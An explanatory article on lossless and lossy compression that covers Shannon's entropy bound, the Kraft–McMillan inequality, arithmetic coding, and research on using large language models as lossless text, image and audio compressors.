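# Lossless and lossy compression: why a generative model cannot compress losslessly below Shannon's bound

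## Lossless and lossy compression, entropy and Shannon's bound

Data compression uses an encoder to turn a file into a shorter string of bits and a decoder to turn that string back into a file. Compression is lossless if the decoded file is always identical to the original, as with ZIP archives and PNG images, and lossy if it may differ. JPEG photographs and nearly all online video use lossy compression. The decoder returns something close enough for a viewer, but it cannot recover the detail that the encoder dropped.

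The American mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon published the theory almost complete in 1948. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* described communication as the problem of reproducing at one point, "either exactly or approximately", a message selected at another. Each source of data has an entropy, a number of bits that depends only on the probabilities with which the source produces its messages. Shannon found that no lossless code, which must reproduce the message exactly, has an average length below the source's entropy, a limit known as Shannon's bound.

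A generative model is a trained model that defines a probability distribution over data, such as texts or images, and can draw new samples from it. It can be used for compression in two ways. An encoder can use the model's probabilities to give likely files short codes, which is lossless. Alternatively, a decoder can use the model to fill in what the encoder left out. The result is plausible, and perhaps even sharper than the original, but not necessarily identical to it. Neither method can reproduce files exactly using fewer bits on average than the entropy, partly because there are too few short bit strings to give each file its own.

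### Counting files

No lossless program can shrink every file, though companies occasionally announce one that supposedly does. Might's *Impossibly good compression* shows why with three-bit files. There are eight of them, from 000 to 111, but only four two-bit files. A program that turns every three-bit file into a two-bit file must turn at least two different files into the same one, and no decoder can then tell which of the two was the original. Some vendors reply that their method works only above a minimum size of b bits, but Might points out that the same problem occurs when the method is applied to all files of b + 1 bits.

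The argument also limits how many files a compressor can shrink by a given amount. There are 2^n files of n bits. If a compressor takes k bits or more off a file, it leaves a string of at most n − k bits, and the number of such strings, counting the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1.

Different files need different compressed strings, so the compressor can shorten fewer than 2^(n−k+1) of the 2^n files by at least k bits, which is fewer than one in 2^(k−1). Fewer than one file in 512 can be shortened by at least 10 bits, and fewer than one in 2^79 by at least 10 bytes. The count doesn't depend on how the compressor works, so the limit holds even if the compressor contains a neural network of any size and runs for a year on each file.

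ZIP programs are still useful because the files people keep are a tiny and very unrepresentative fraction of all possible files. In Might's example, if 000 and 101 are the only documents that ever occur, a compressor can write them as 0 and 1. Explaining this requires knowing how likely each file is, which counting alone ignores.

### Sources and entropy

Shannon represented the source of the data as a random process that produces each possible message x with some probability p(x), and "source" has that meaning from here on. One of his examples was written English, and he built a series of imitations to show that a random process could resemble it. In the simplest, he drew letters and spaces with equal probability. In later ones, he drew each letter according to how often it follows the letter before it, and finally he did the same with whole words. To draw letters this way by hand, he opened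 a book at random, noted a letter, opened the book at another page, read until that letter came up, and wrote down the letter after it. The version with words includes the sequence "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought not at all unreasonable as English.

By the definition above, this was already a generative model, though a small one worked by hand. One could draw samples from it and compute the probability it assigned to any given text. The samples look somewhat like English, but they are not copies of anything anybody wrote.

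The information in a message is log₂(1/p(x)) bits: one bit for a message of probability 1/2, ten bits for a message of probability 1/1,024. The entropy of the source is the average of this quantity over everything that the source produces:

H = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

Entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain. With M possible outcomes, it reaches its maximum of log₂ M when all are equally likely.

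Shannon gives the example of a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The four letters carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits of information, so the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

Long messages make it easiest to see why this average governs the length of codes. A message of 1,000 letters from this source will very probably contain about 500 As, 250 Bs and 125 each of C and D. Each message with that make-up has a probability of about 2^(−1,750), so there must be about 2^1,750 of them. There are far more possible messages, 4^1,000 or 2^2,000, but nearly all of them practically never occur. Numbering the ones that do takes about 1,750 bits. Shannon proved more generally that, for most purposes, we can treat the long messages of N symbols as though there were just 2^(HN) of them, all equally likely.

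Entropy is a property of a source, not of an individual file. Shannon mentions a machine that calculates the digits of π. The digits look random, and an ordinary compressor would save little beyond what it gains from there being only ten symbols. But the machine can produce only one message, so its entropy is zero, and nothing needs to be transmitted because a second machine at the receiving end could calculate the same digits. Shannon adds that this may be impractical, in which case one may choose to treat the digits as random. The same reasoning applies to anything else the sender and receiver both have beforehand, which information theorists call side information. Side information can lower the entropy of the message that remains to be sent, but can never raise it.

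### The proof

A code assigns each source symbol a codeword, which is a string of bits, and the encoder writes the codewords one after another. The decoder must then split the string back into codewords. McMillan's *Two Inequalities Implied by Unique Decipherability* (1956) illustrates the difficulty with English written without spaces, where "together" and "to get her" look the same. A code is uniquely decodable if no two different sequences of symbols produce the same string. The simplest way to ensure this is to use a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, such as 0, 10, 110 and 111. McMillan's example 1, 10, 100 is not a prefix code, but it is uniquely decodable because each 1 marks the start of a codeword.

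Here are three codes for Shannon's four letters. The last two rows give the average length and the sum of 2^(−length) over the codewords, which the proof uses.

| Letter | Probability | Matched code | Uniform code | Ambiguous code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 00 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 01 | 1 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 10 | 00 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 11 | 01 |
| Average length | | 1.75 bits | 2 bits | 1.25 bits |
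| Sum of 2^(−length) | | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The ambiguous code beats the entropy comfortably, but its output 00 could be either C or AA. McMillan showed that any code with such short codewords must fail in this way. If l(x) is the length of the codeword for x, every uniquely decodable code satisfies

Σ 2^(−l(x)) ≤ 1,

now known as the Kraft–McMillan inequality. Short codewords are in limited supply. A one-bit codeword uses up half of the total, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and so on.

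McMillan's own proof uses functions of a complex variable. *Kraft-McMillan Inequality and Huffman Coding* (Weissman, Prakash and Wan, 2018) gives a shorter one. Raising the sum, K, to the power k and multiplying out produces one term for each sequence of k codewords. Each term equals 2^(−i), where i is the total length of the sequence in bits. There are only 2^i binary strings of length i, and in a uniquely decodable code no two sequences of codewords give the same string, so at most 2^i terms share the same i, and together they add up to at most 1. If the longest codeword has m bits, i runs from 1 to at most km, so K^k ≤ km for every k. K must therefore be at most 1, because otherwise K^k would grow exponentially with k while km grows only linearly, and the inequality would fail for large enough k.

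Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix code with exactly those lengths. Uniquely decodable codes that are not prefix codes therefore cannot compress better than the best prefix code.

To get from here to entropy, turn the lengths into probabilities by setting q(x) = 2^(−l(x))/K. These numbers are positive and add up to 1, so q is a probability distribution. Rearranged, the definition reads l(x) = log₂(1/q(x)) + log₂(1/K), and averaging over the source gives the average length L:

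L = Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x)) + log₂(1/K).

The sum on the right is the cross-entropy of p and q, the average code length when data from the source p are coded with the probabilities q. It splits into the entropy and a remainder:

L = H + D(p‖q) + log₂(1/K), where D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The last term is not negative, because K is at most 1. D is not negative either, because the natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1. Setting t = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over the source shows that −D is at most a positive constant times (Σ q(x) − Σ p(x)), which is 1 − 1 = 0. So D ≥ 0, and L ≥ H. Equality requires K = 1 and q = p, so each codeword must have exactly log₂(1/p(x)) bits. The matched code in the table meets this condition, and its average length equals the entropy, 1.75 bits.

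Sources differ on who deserves credit for the result for prefix codes. In *Minimum Expected Length of Fixed-to-Variable Lossless Compression without Prefix Constraints*, Szpankowski and Verdú object that people frequently attribute it to Shannon, who they say never dealt with the limits of such codes, and they credit McMillan instead. McMillan himself wrote that it "of course, also follows from the basic theorems of Shannon". Shannon's own version concerns the long-run rate at which symbols can be sent over a channel, and he proved it differently.

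The identity for L also gives the number of extra bits a code uses when its model is wrong. Every code's lengths imply a distribution q. The uniform code in the table corresponds to a model in which all four letters are equally likely. On Shannon's source its cross-entropy is 2 bits per letter, which exceeds the entropy by the KL divergence D, here 0.25 bits. If the letters really are equally likely and the encoder uses the matched code instead, it uses an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits per letter, when the entropy is 2. The excess is 0.25 bits in both cases by coincidence, as KL divergence is not symmetric in general. A better generative model has a smaller D, but once D reaches zero, no improvement to the model can shorten the code further.

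A code can come within one bit of the bound. Shannon rounded log₂(1/p(x)) up to a whole number for each message and built a code with those lengths, which gives an average length of less than H + 1 bits. For single symbols, the extra bit can be large relative to the entropy. Weissman and colleagues take a source with two symbols of probability 0.99 and 0.01, whose entropy is 0.081 bits. Shannon's rounding gives codewords of 1 and 7 bits and an average of 1.06, and even the best code for one symbol at a time needs a full bit, more than twelve times the entropy. Coding N symbols together as a block spreads the extra bit across all of them. Arithmetic coding, the method used with language models, treats a whole file as one block.

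### Codes and files that come in under the entropy

The bound applies to the average length, so a single file can come out far shorter. A message of 1,000 As takes 1,000 bits in the matched code, against an average of 1,750. A single file's length is better compared with log₂(1/p(x)), often called its ideal length. *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* (Kontoyiannis and Verdú, 2012) proves that under any prefix code, the chance of a file coming out more than t bits shorter than its ideal length is at most 2^(−t). For 20 bits, that is about one in a million. The 1,000 As do not beat their ideal length, which is also 1,000 bits. Their encoding is short because they are likely compared with other messages from this source, although the source will still produce them only once in 2^1,000 tries.

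The average itself can also fall below H if the decoder learns where each message ends from information outside the code. The proof assumed that codewords follow one another with nothing to mark where each ends. Files on a disk are different, as Szpankowski and Verdú point out, because a directory records where each file starts and stops. The encoder can then use both 0 and 00 without confusion, and can even use the empty string. The best such one-shot code lists the possible messages from most to least probable and assigns them the strings (empty), 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. For one letter from Shannon's source, A becomes the empty string, B becomes 0, C becomes 1 and D becomes 00. The average length is 0.625 bits, while the entropy is 1.75 bits.

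At first sight this wrecks the theorem. What has happened is that part of the information has moved into the length of the string, which the decoder reads without anyone counting it. To identify a message one needs its length, and then a choice among the strings of that length, which takes at most as many bits as the string has. So H is at most L plus the entropy of the length. The length is one whole number, and a whole number whose average is L has an entropy of at most log₂(L + 1) + log₂ e bits, where log₂ e is about 1.44. Since the best one-shot code never averages more than H, the two facts combine into the limit that Alon and Orlitsky (2002), in *A Lower Bound on the Expected Length of 1-1 Codes*, established:

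L ≥ H − log₂(H + 1) − log₂ e.

For a source with an entropy of a million bits per file, the possible saving is at most 21.4 bits, or about 0.002%. For one letter, the formula gives a negative number, which sets no useful limit, so the toy example could show a large saving. Actual savings tend to be smaller than the formula allows. For n fair coin flips, Szpankowski and Verdú find an average of n − 2 + (n + 2)/2^n bits. Three flips take 1.625 bits instead of 3, but a million flips save only about two bits. For other sources with independent symbols, the saving grows as half of log₂ n, which is roughly ten bits for a million symbols, give or take a constant.

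I would not expect anyone to notice this in practice.

*Universal Compression with Side Information from a Correlated Source* (2019) compares codes with and without the prefix condition for compressors that must learn the statistics of the source as they go, and finds that the two kinds perform almost equally well. Having to learn the statistics adds much more to the compressed length than the choice between them. For a 32-kilobyte sequence with an entropy of one bit per byte, both kinds need about 2.25 times the entropy. *Single-shot lossy compression* (2026) uses entropy to measure the storage that a lossless copy needs, with or without the prefix condition, as long as the entropy is not too small.

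Sources with memory allow one more exception of the same kind. Dalai and Leonardi (2008), in *On Unique Decodability*, observed that if some symbols can never follow others, a code may be reversible on everything the source can produce and still violate the Kraft–McMillan inequality. In their example, only A or C can follow A, only B or D can follow B, and any of the four letters can follow C or D, with all permitted choices equally likely. The first letter carries 2 bits and each later one 1.5 bits on average, so n letters have an entropy of 1.5n + 0.5 bits. A code can write A as 0, B as 1, C as 01 and D as 10. The string 01 could also stand for AB, but the source never produces AB, so it must be C. This code averages 1.5n bits, half a bit under the entropy. Della Fiore (2026), in *Pareto-type finite-block optimality for source codes*, constructs a code with a slightly lower average at every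 message length from two letters up (2.875 bits instead of 3 for two letters), though the total saving is still at most one bit per message. Here too, decoding requires knowing where the message ends, since a final 0 could otherwise be the first half of a C.

### Decoding from too few bits

Suppose the encoder can send only b bits, where b is well below the entropy. The decoder can contain the best generative model ever trained, and it can use random numbers, as generative models do when they produce samples. The encoder can even know the random seed. For any fixed seed chosen independently of the file, the decoder is a function from b-bit strings to files. There are 2^b such strings, so the decoder has at most 2^b possible outputs, and it cannot recover any file outside that set. The chance of exact recovery is therefore at most the combined probability of the 2^b most likely files. This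 bound holds for every seed, so choosing the seed at random does not help.

If an encoder compresses 1,000 random bits to 900, with all 2^1,000 strings equally likely, the decoder can return at most 2^900 different strings. It therefore returns the right one with probability at most 2^900/2^1,000 = 2^(−100), or about 8 in 10^31. Sending the first 900 bits and having the decoder toss a coin for each of the other 100 achieves this maximum without a model.

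Random bits are the worst case. A good model helps with structured data because it identifies which 2^b files are worth covering, but even a perfect model cannot make reliable compression below the entropy possible. A message of 1,000 letters from Shannon's source, for example, has an entropy of 1,750 bits. If the encoder may use only 1,600, an inequality of Kontoyiannis and Verdú for the best possible fixed-length code implies that fewer than one message in 100,000 is recovered exactly, even though the probabilities are known exactly. At the same rate, that fraction approaches zero as messages get longer. They also note that, under mild conditions on the source, the number of bits needed per symbol tends to H for long messages at any fixed failure rate below 100%, so even accepting failure 99% of the time saves practically nothing on long messages.

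A more general tool is the inequality that Robert Fano derived at MIT in the early 1950s. Let X be the original, one of M possible files, let Y be whatever the decoder receives, and let P be the probability that its best guess at X is wrong. Write H(X|Y) for the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about X that remains on average once Y is known. Then

H(X|Y) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(M − 1),

where h(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event of probability P and is never more than one bit. The two terms correspond to two questions that would settle what X is: whether the guess is right, which takes at most h(P) bits to answer, and, if it is wrong, which of the other M − 1 files is the true one. Receiving b bits lowers the uncertainty about X by at most b, so H(X|Y) is at least H − b. It follows that

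P ≥ (H − b − 1)/log₂ M.

For the 1,000 random bits sent in 900, Fano's inequality puts the chance of error at 9.9% or more. The counting argument gave practically 100%, so Fano's bound is loose here. But it requires only the entropy and the number of possible files, and it applies to any decoder and any kind of evidence Y.

To get around this, one of Might's readers proposed sending a hash of the file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and having the decoder try every possible file until one fits. With a 900-bit hash, 2^100 of the thousand-bit files fit each value on average, and the decoder cannot determine which of them to return. The reader also suggested sending the number of files the decoder must try before it reaches the right one, but that number, written in binary, is the file itself. A generative model improves the scheme because the decoder can choose the most likely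 file that fits the hash, but for long messages this becomes reliable only when the hash has more bits per symbol than the entropy of the source.

A more sensible plan is to let the model guess and then correct its mistakes. Shannon imagined an observer who sees both the original, X, and the received version, Y, and sends the receiver whatever is needed to repair Y. He proved that this takes H(X|Y) bits and cannot reliably take fewer. In his example, the source produces 1,000 random bits per second and one in a hundred arrives wrong. Correcting the ten errors each second takes 81 bits, because the receiver does not know where they are.

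The guess and the corrections together form a lossless code, which takes at least b + H(X|Y) bits, and this is never less than H. A better model makes better guesses and so shortens the list of corrections, but the remaining corrections must still be sent. If the application can tolerate errors, the sender can leave out some or all of the corrections, and the rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits needed for a permitted amount of error. The reconstruction may then be very convincing, but any agreement with the original beyond what the received bits determine comes from the model guessing correctly, and the receiver cannot tell the correct guesses from the wrong ones.

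## A language model used as a lossless text compressor

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a text gives the probability of the whole text, so a language model is a generative model in the sense used above, and it implies an ideal code length for any text. There are too many possible texts to list with their codewords, but arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, computes the codeword for one text without listing the others.

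### Arithmetic coding

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. It divides this interval among all the possible first tokens, in a fixed order, giving each a share proportional to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that actually comes first. Then it runs the model again with that token as context, divides the kept share among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the text.

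Suppose a text consists of three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The position of each token's share depends on the total probability of the tokens that precede it in the fixed order. In this example, those totals are 0, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Token | Probability | Interval kept | Width | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.125 | 2 bits |
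| Third | 0.8 | 0.2625 to 0.3625 | 0.1 | 0.32 bits |

The joint probability is 0.1, so the ideal length is 3.32 bits. A string of bits also stands for an interval, since each bit selects the lower or upper half of the remaining range. For example, 0 stands for 0 to 0.5, and 01 stands for 0.25 to 0.5. The encoder must output a string whose interval lies entirely inside the final one. Four bits are not enough, because 0100 starts too low (at 0.25) and 0101 ends too high (at 0.375). The five-bit string 01001 covers 0.28125 to 0.3125, which fits.

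A text of probability P never needs more bits than log₂(1/P) rounded up to a whole number, plus one. Bit strings of that length stand for intervals at most half as wide as the final interval, so at least one of them must fall entirely inside it. The limit is five bits in the example, and it is always less than two bits above the ideal length. The rounding happens once per file rather than once per token, which matters a great deal when most tokens take less than a bit or two. In *LLMZip*, Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) coded the same Wikipedia text both ways with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. The text took 0.845 bits per character when they rounded every token up to a whole number of bits, and 0.710 with arithmetic coding.

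The decoder has the same model. It receives 01001, which it can treat as the number 0.28125. It runs the model with no context, gets the same probabilities as the encoder, and divides up the interval from 0 to 1 in the same way. The first token is the one whose share contains 0.28125. The decoder adds that token to the context and runs the model again to find the second token in the same way, then the third. The file also needs a token count or a special token at the end so that the decoder stops in the right place.

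The encoder and decoder both use the model's probabilities without sampling from them. A chatbot draws its next token at random according to those probabilities, while the decoder determines it from the received number. If the model had given the third token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.8, that token would have taken about 10 bits instead of 0.32, and the decoder would still have recovered it. A poor model makes the file longer but can't introduce errors, as long as every token has a nonzero probability. One recent compressor ensures this by turning the probabilities into whole numbers that add up to 2^24 and giving every token at least 1, so no token takes more than 24 bits.

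Feeding the decoder random bits instead of a compressed file makes it generate new text. The decoder produces each token with the probability the model assigns to it, so the output is a sample from the model.

### Chinchilla against gzip, PNG and FLAC

Researchers had combined neural networks with arithmetic coding since the 1990s. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) applied the method to existing large language models, including Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They prepared a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photographs, recorded speech and random data. The models could take only short contexts, so the researchers cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each piece separately. For comparison, they used the general-purpose compressors gzip and LZMA2, the image format PNG and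 the audio format FLAC.

The table gives compression rates (compressed size as a percentage of original size), so lower is better. The conventional programs had the advantage of working on each gigabyte as a whole. The last column adds the model's size to that of the compressed text.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random data | Text, model counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
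| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 | 89.5 |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 | 14,008.3 |

These figures come from the results table of the final version. In the preprint, Chinchilla's figures were 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech, and the final version's abstract still contains those numbers.

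Chinchilla's result on text was expected, because training a language model minimises its cross-entropy on text, which is the same as minimising the length of the compressed text. Its results on images and speech were surprising, because it had trained almost entirely on text and still beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, the data those formats were designed for. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the statistics of a piece from its first few hundred bytes and predicts the rest better. The small network, which they had trained only on Wikipedia, could not do this. Its output for images was more than twice the size of the originals, though the images could still be recovered exactly. No compressor made the random data smaller, as expected from the counting argument.

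The images and recordings were rather unlike ordinary files. The researchers cut the photographs into greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels and reduced the speech from 16 bits per sample to 8 before compressing it, so the method was lossless only for the 8-bit recordings. They also used only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. A working compressor would need a way to code tokens outside those 100, which the paper's appendix does not describe.

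The reduction to 8 bits matters. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, compressed recordings from the same speech collection at their full 16 bits. FLAC reduced them to 57% of their size and Llama 2 only to 61%. Over twelve datasets of speech, music, birdsong and sound effects, Llama 2 beat FLAC on just one, a set of spoken digits at 8 bits. Networks that Long and colleagues trained on audio did better, with compression ratios that were on average 217% higher than FLAC's at 8 bits and 18% higher at 16 bits. But at the 24 bits of professional recordings, FLAC reduced files to 61% of their original size and the networks only to 68%. According to the researchers, a likely reason is that the lowest bits of a 24-bit sample are largely inaudible noise, for which FLAC's simple code may already be nearly optimal. A lossless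 compressor has to keep all of this noise, which adds to the entropy because it is unpredictable.

Delétang and colleagues also generated text with Chinchilla. They gave it 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, ending in the middle of a sentence about hereditary peers who also hold a life peerage, and sampled three 100-byte continuations. In the article, such a peer keeps a seat in the House without having to be elected. In the samples, the peer may use either title, may choose between the titles, or may elect to sit as a life peer. All three are plausible encyclopedia text, but none matches the article's content. At Chinchilla's average compression rate on this kind of text, about 66 bits would have been enough for the decoder to reproduce the article's actual next 100 bytes.

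### Counting the model's own size

A receiver who does not have the model needs a copy of it as well as the compressed text. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times as much as the data it compressed. It saves 14.7% of the size of the text compared with LZMA2, so at that rate it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of text before the savings matched the size of the model. The small network's parameters add only 0.7 percentage points to its compression rate, and it still beats LZMA2. It was trained on the first tenth of the test text, which would normally be cheating, but here the compressed size includes the parameters and therefore anything the network memorised.

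Each amount of data therefore has a best model size. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) describes a search for it, using networks trained on 165 gigabytes of text, images and audio and tested on a gigabyte of new data of each type. Even with their parameters counted in the compressed size, networks with only millions of parameters compressed better than gzip, LZMA2 and the specialized formats PNG, JPEG-XL and FLAC. On audio, the best network reduced the data to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC.

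The sender can also avoid sending any parameters. Sender and receiver can start from identical untrained networks and train them on the file as they go, using each token as a training example once it has been coded. The receiver then needs only the training program, which takes up a few kilobytes. However, both sides have to do all of the training, which is why Delétang and colleagues did not try this with large models.

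Leaving out the model's size is fair if the receiver already has the model, because it is then side information. The size of a ZIP file likewise excludes the unzip program. But whether the model is counted can decide a comparison. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combined a language model of 135 million parameters with several simpler predictors and compressed enwik8, a standard 100-megabyte test file from Wikipedia, to 11.7 megabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the model alone takes 270 megabytes, so if the receiver lacks the model and this is the only file to send, sending it uncompressed takes less data.

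### The entropy of English

If a compressor gets English down to a certain number of bits per character, the entropy of English can't be higher than that. People were using this to estimate the entropy long before there were language models. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* gives 4.14 bits per letter based on the frequencies of single letters, 3.56 based on pairs, about 3.3 based on triples, and 2.62 based on word frequencies. Each figure is the entropy of a source simpler than English, one defined only by those frequencies.

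In a 1951 paper, Shannon used a person instead of a bigger frequency table to predict text. The subject guessed each character of an unfamiliar text until told the guess was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times, the second 8 times and the third 3 times. Two characters took four guesses, two took five, and the remaining eight took more. Shannon noted that the list of guess counts contains the same information as the text. Recovering the text from the list would require an identical twin of the subject, who "must be mathematically, not just biologically identical" and would make the same guesses in the same order. A modern decoder uses its copy of the language model in the same way, to reproduce the encoder's predictions.

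Most of the guess counts are 1, so their entropy is low and easy to estimate. Shannon proved bounds that *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* restates. If p_r is the share of characters that take r guesses, the entropy H per character satisfies

Σ r(p_r − p_(r+1)) log₂ r ≤ H ≤ Σ p_r log₂(1/p_r).

For the 102-character passage, the right-hand side is between 1.2 and 1.5 bits, depending on how the last eight guess counts are distributed. Shannon estimated an entropy of around one bit per letter from longer experiments in which the subject could see up to 100 preceding letters.

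The upper bound holds for any subject who guesses consistently. The lower bound is much weaker evidence, because its proof assumes that the subject always guesses in the true order of probability. If a text were completely predictable but the subject always needed two guesses, the lower bound would come out as 2 bits, although the entropy is zero.

By 1978, Cover and King had obtained an upper estimate of 1.3 bits per character by having subjects bet on the next letter. Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the subjects with LLaMA-7B and got 0.709 on a Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces. The model predicted each token from up to 511 preceding tokens. With at most 31, the figure rose to 0.914.

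Such a figure is only an upper bound on the entropy of English. It exceeds the entropy by the KL divergence between English and the model, and calculating that divergence would require the true probabilities of English. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025), which compares 56 open models, notes that these probabilities can only be approximated. If a compressor reaches 0.84 bits per character, the entropy is at most about 0.84, but it could be 0.8 or 0.4. A better model may lower the bound, but failure to find one would not show that the bound had reached the entropy.

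Even the upper bound is valid only if the model has not seen the text. A model that memorised a passage in training can code it in very few bits, even if a new reader would find it hard to predict. LLaMA's training data appear to have included Wikipedia, so Valmeekam and colleagues also tested it on a book that Project Gutenberg had only just released, and the bound rose to 0.842. This figure is the more reliable of the two, but not completely so, because the book, *Legends of Texas*, dates from 1924 and parts of it may have been online elsewhere.

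More recent work casts doubt on whether English has a single entropy per character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the code length per character depends on the amount of preceding text, using four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Shannon had thought the entropy levels off after about 100 characters. On ordinary web text, the code length was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, and beyond 1,000 characters three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. The researchers also found, by counting rather than using a model, weak statistical dependence between characters thousands of places apart. For poetry, the code length was higher and did seem to level off.

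If the decline continued forever, the entropy per character of an endless text could even be zero, as an older conjecture holds. The data are consistent with this but far from showing it. Scheibner and colleagues also caution that the differences between genres may partly reflect the models' training data. For now, an estimate of the entropy of English means little without the type of text and the context length used.

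In *Nacrith*, Tacconelli reports compressing a test file to 0.918 bits per byte, below the "Shannon entropy bounds" of order zero, one and two. This is possible because those bounds are the entropies of cruder sources than English, defined only by the frequencies of single bytes or short groups of bytes, much like Shannon's figures of 4.14 and 3.56 bits. Any decent compressor that uses longer contexts can beat them, and this has no bearing on the entropy of the actual source. The file is also the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which is very probably in the training data of a model trained on web text.

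### Ranks and speed

UW SyFI Lab's *Meet LLMc* (2025) introduced an open-source compressor from the University of Washington that revives Shannon's guess counts. LLMc stores each token's rank in the model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least likely, instead of using the probabilities directly. Its developers report that it produces smaller files than ZIP and LZMA on Wikipedia, stories and scientific abstracts.

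Storing ranks is simple, but it discards the model's confidence. A correct first guess is stored as 1 whether the model gave it a probability of 99% or 20%. With LLaMA-7B, Valmeekam and colleagues needed 1.08 bits per character when they compressed the ranks with a standard program, but 0.71 with arithmetic coding. A better code for the ranks can reduce this loss. In *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) used a model with half a billion parameters to compress a text by a factor of 6.2 with ranks and 7.1 with arithmetic coding.

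Adams and colleagues focused mainly on speed. On an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor for data centres, their fastest configuration handled 181 kilobytes of text per second and made the text 7.17 times smaller. The conventional program zstd made it only 3.06 times smaller, but ran at 587 megabytes per second, more than 3,000 times as fast. The original implementation spent 97% of its time in the arithmetic coder rather than the language model. The coder processed a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step, although the encoder needs only the interval for the actual next token. Computing just that interval made compression about 19 times faster. Adams and colleagues think the method could be useful for data that people store for years and rarely read.

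Decompression is harder to speed up than compression because the decoder has to recover each token before it can compute the probabilities for the next one. The encoder has the whole text and can run the model on many positions at once. In *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed an existing decoder at 14.3 kilobytes per second on the newer H100 processor, or more than 19 hours per gigabyte. They made decoding 2.3 to 3 times faster, without changing the compressed size, by keeping nearly all the work on the graphics processor. Not counting the model's size, their smallest files were 2.4 to 2.7 times smaller than those of xz, a strong conventional program.

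They also tried having the model predict six tokens at a time. This cuts the number of sequential steps to a sixth, but the files became two to three times as large. The model predicts the sixth token of a group without knowing the five before it, so the file needs extra bits for whatever those five would have revealed about the sixth (their mutual information). Some of the increase in size came from imperfect predictions, but even perfect predictors could not have avoided the rest.

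### When sender and receiver compute different probabilities

Exact decoding requires the encoder and decoder to divide the interval in exactly the same way, but two computers running the same model may not do so. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Yan and colleagues give an example in 16-bit arithmetic. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049, and subtracting 2,048 then leaves 0. Subtracting 2,048 from 1 and then adding 2,048 gives the correct answer, 1. A language model computes an enormous number of long sums, and a graphics processor may order their terms differently depending on its design, its software and how many positions it is processing at once.

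The resulting differences are tiny, but arithmetic coding magnifies them. Suppose the decoder places the first boundary one millionth too high. Once the text has taken 20 bits to encode, the encoder's interval is only about a millionth wide, so the received number falls in a completely different place in the decoder's version. The decoder picks a wrong token, which becomes part of the context, and the model then predicts the continuation of a different text.

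In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 to compress 100 Wikipedia articles and the beginning of Jane Austen's *Emma* on one MacBook Pro, then decompressed the files on another with a different chip. None came out correctly. An article about *Crush*, a Russian romance film, became sales copy for crushing machines and cement mills, and one about a genus of trilobites became a description in Hindi of a company serving the car and steel industries. The decoder had in effect received random bits, so it generated unrelated text.

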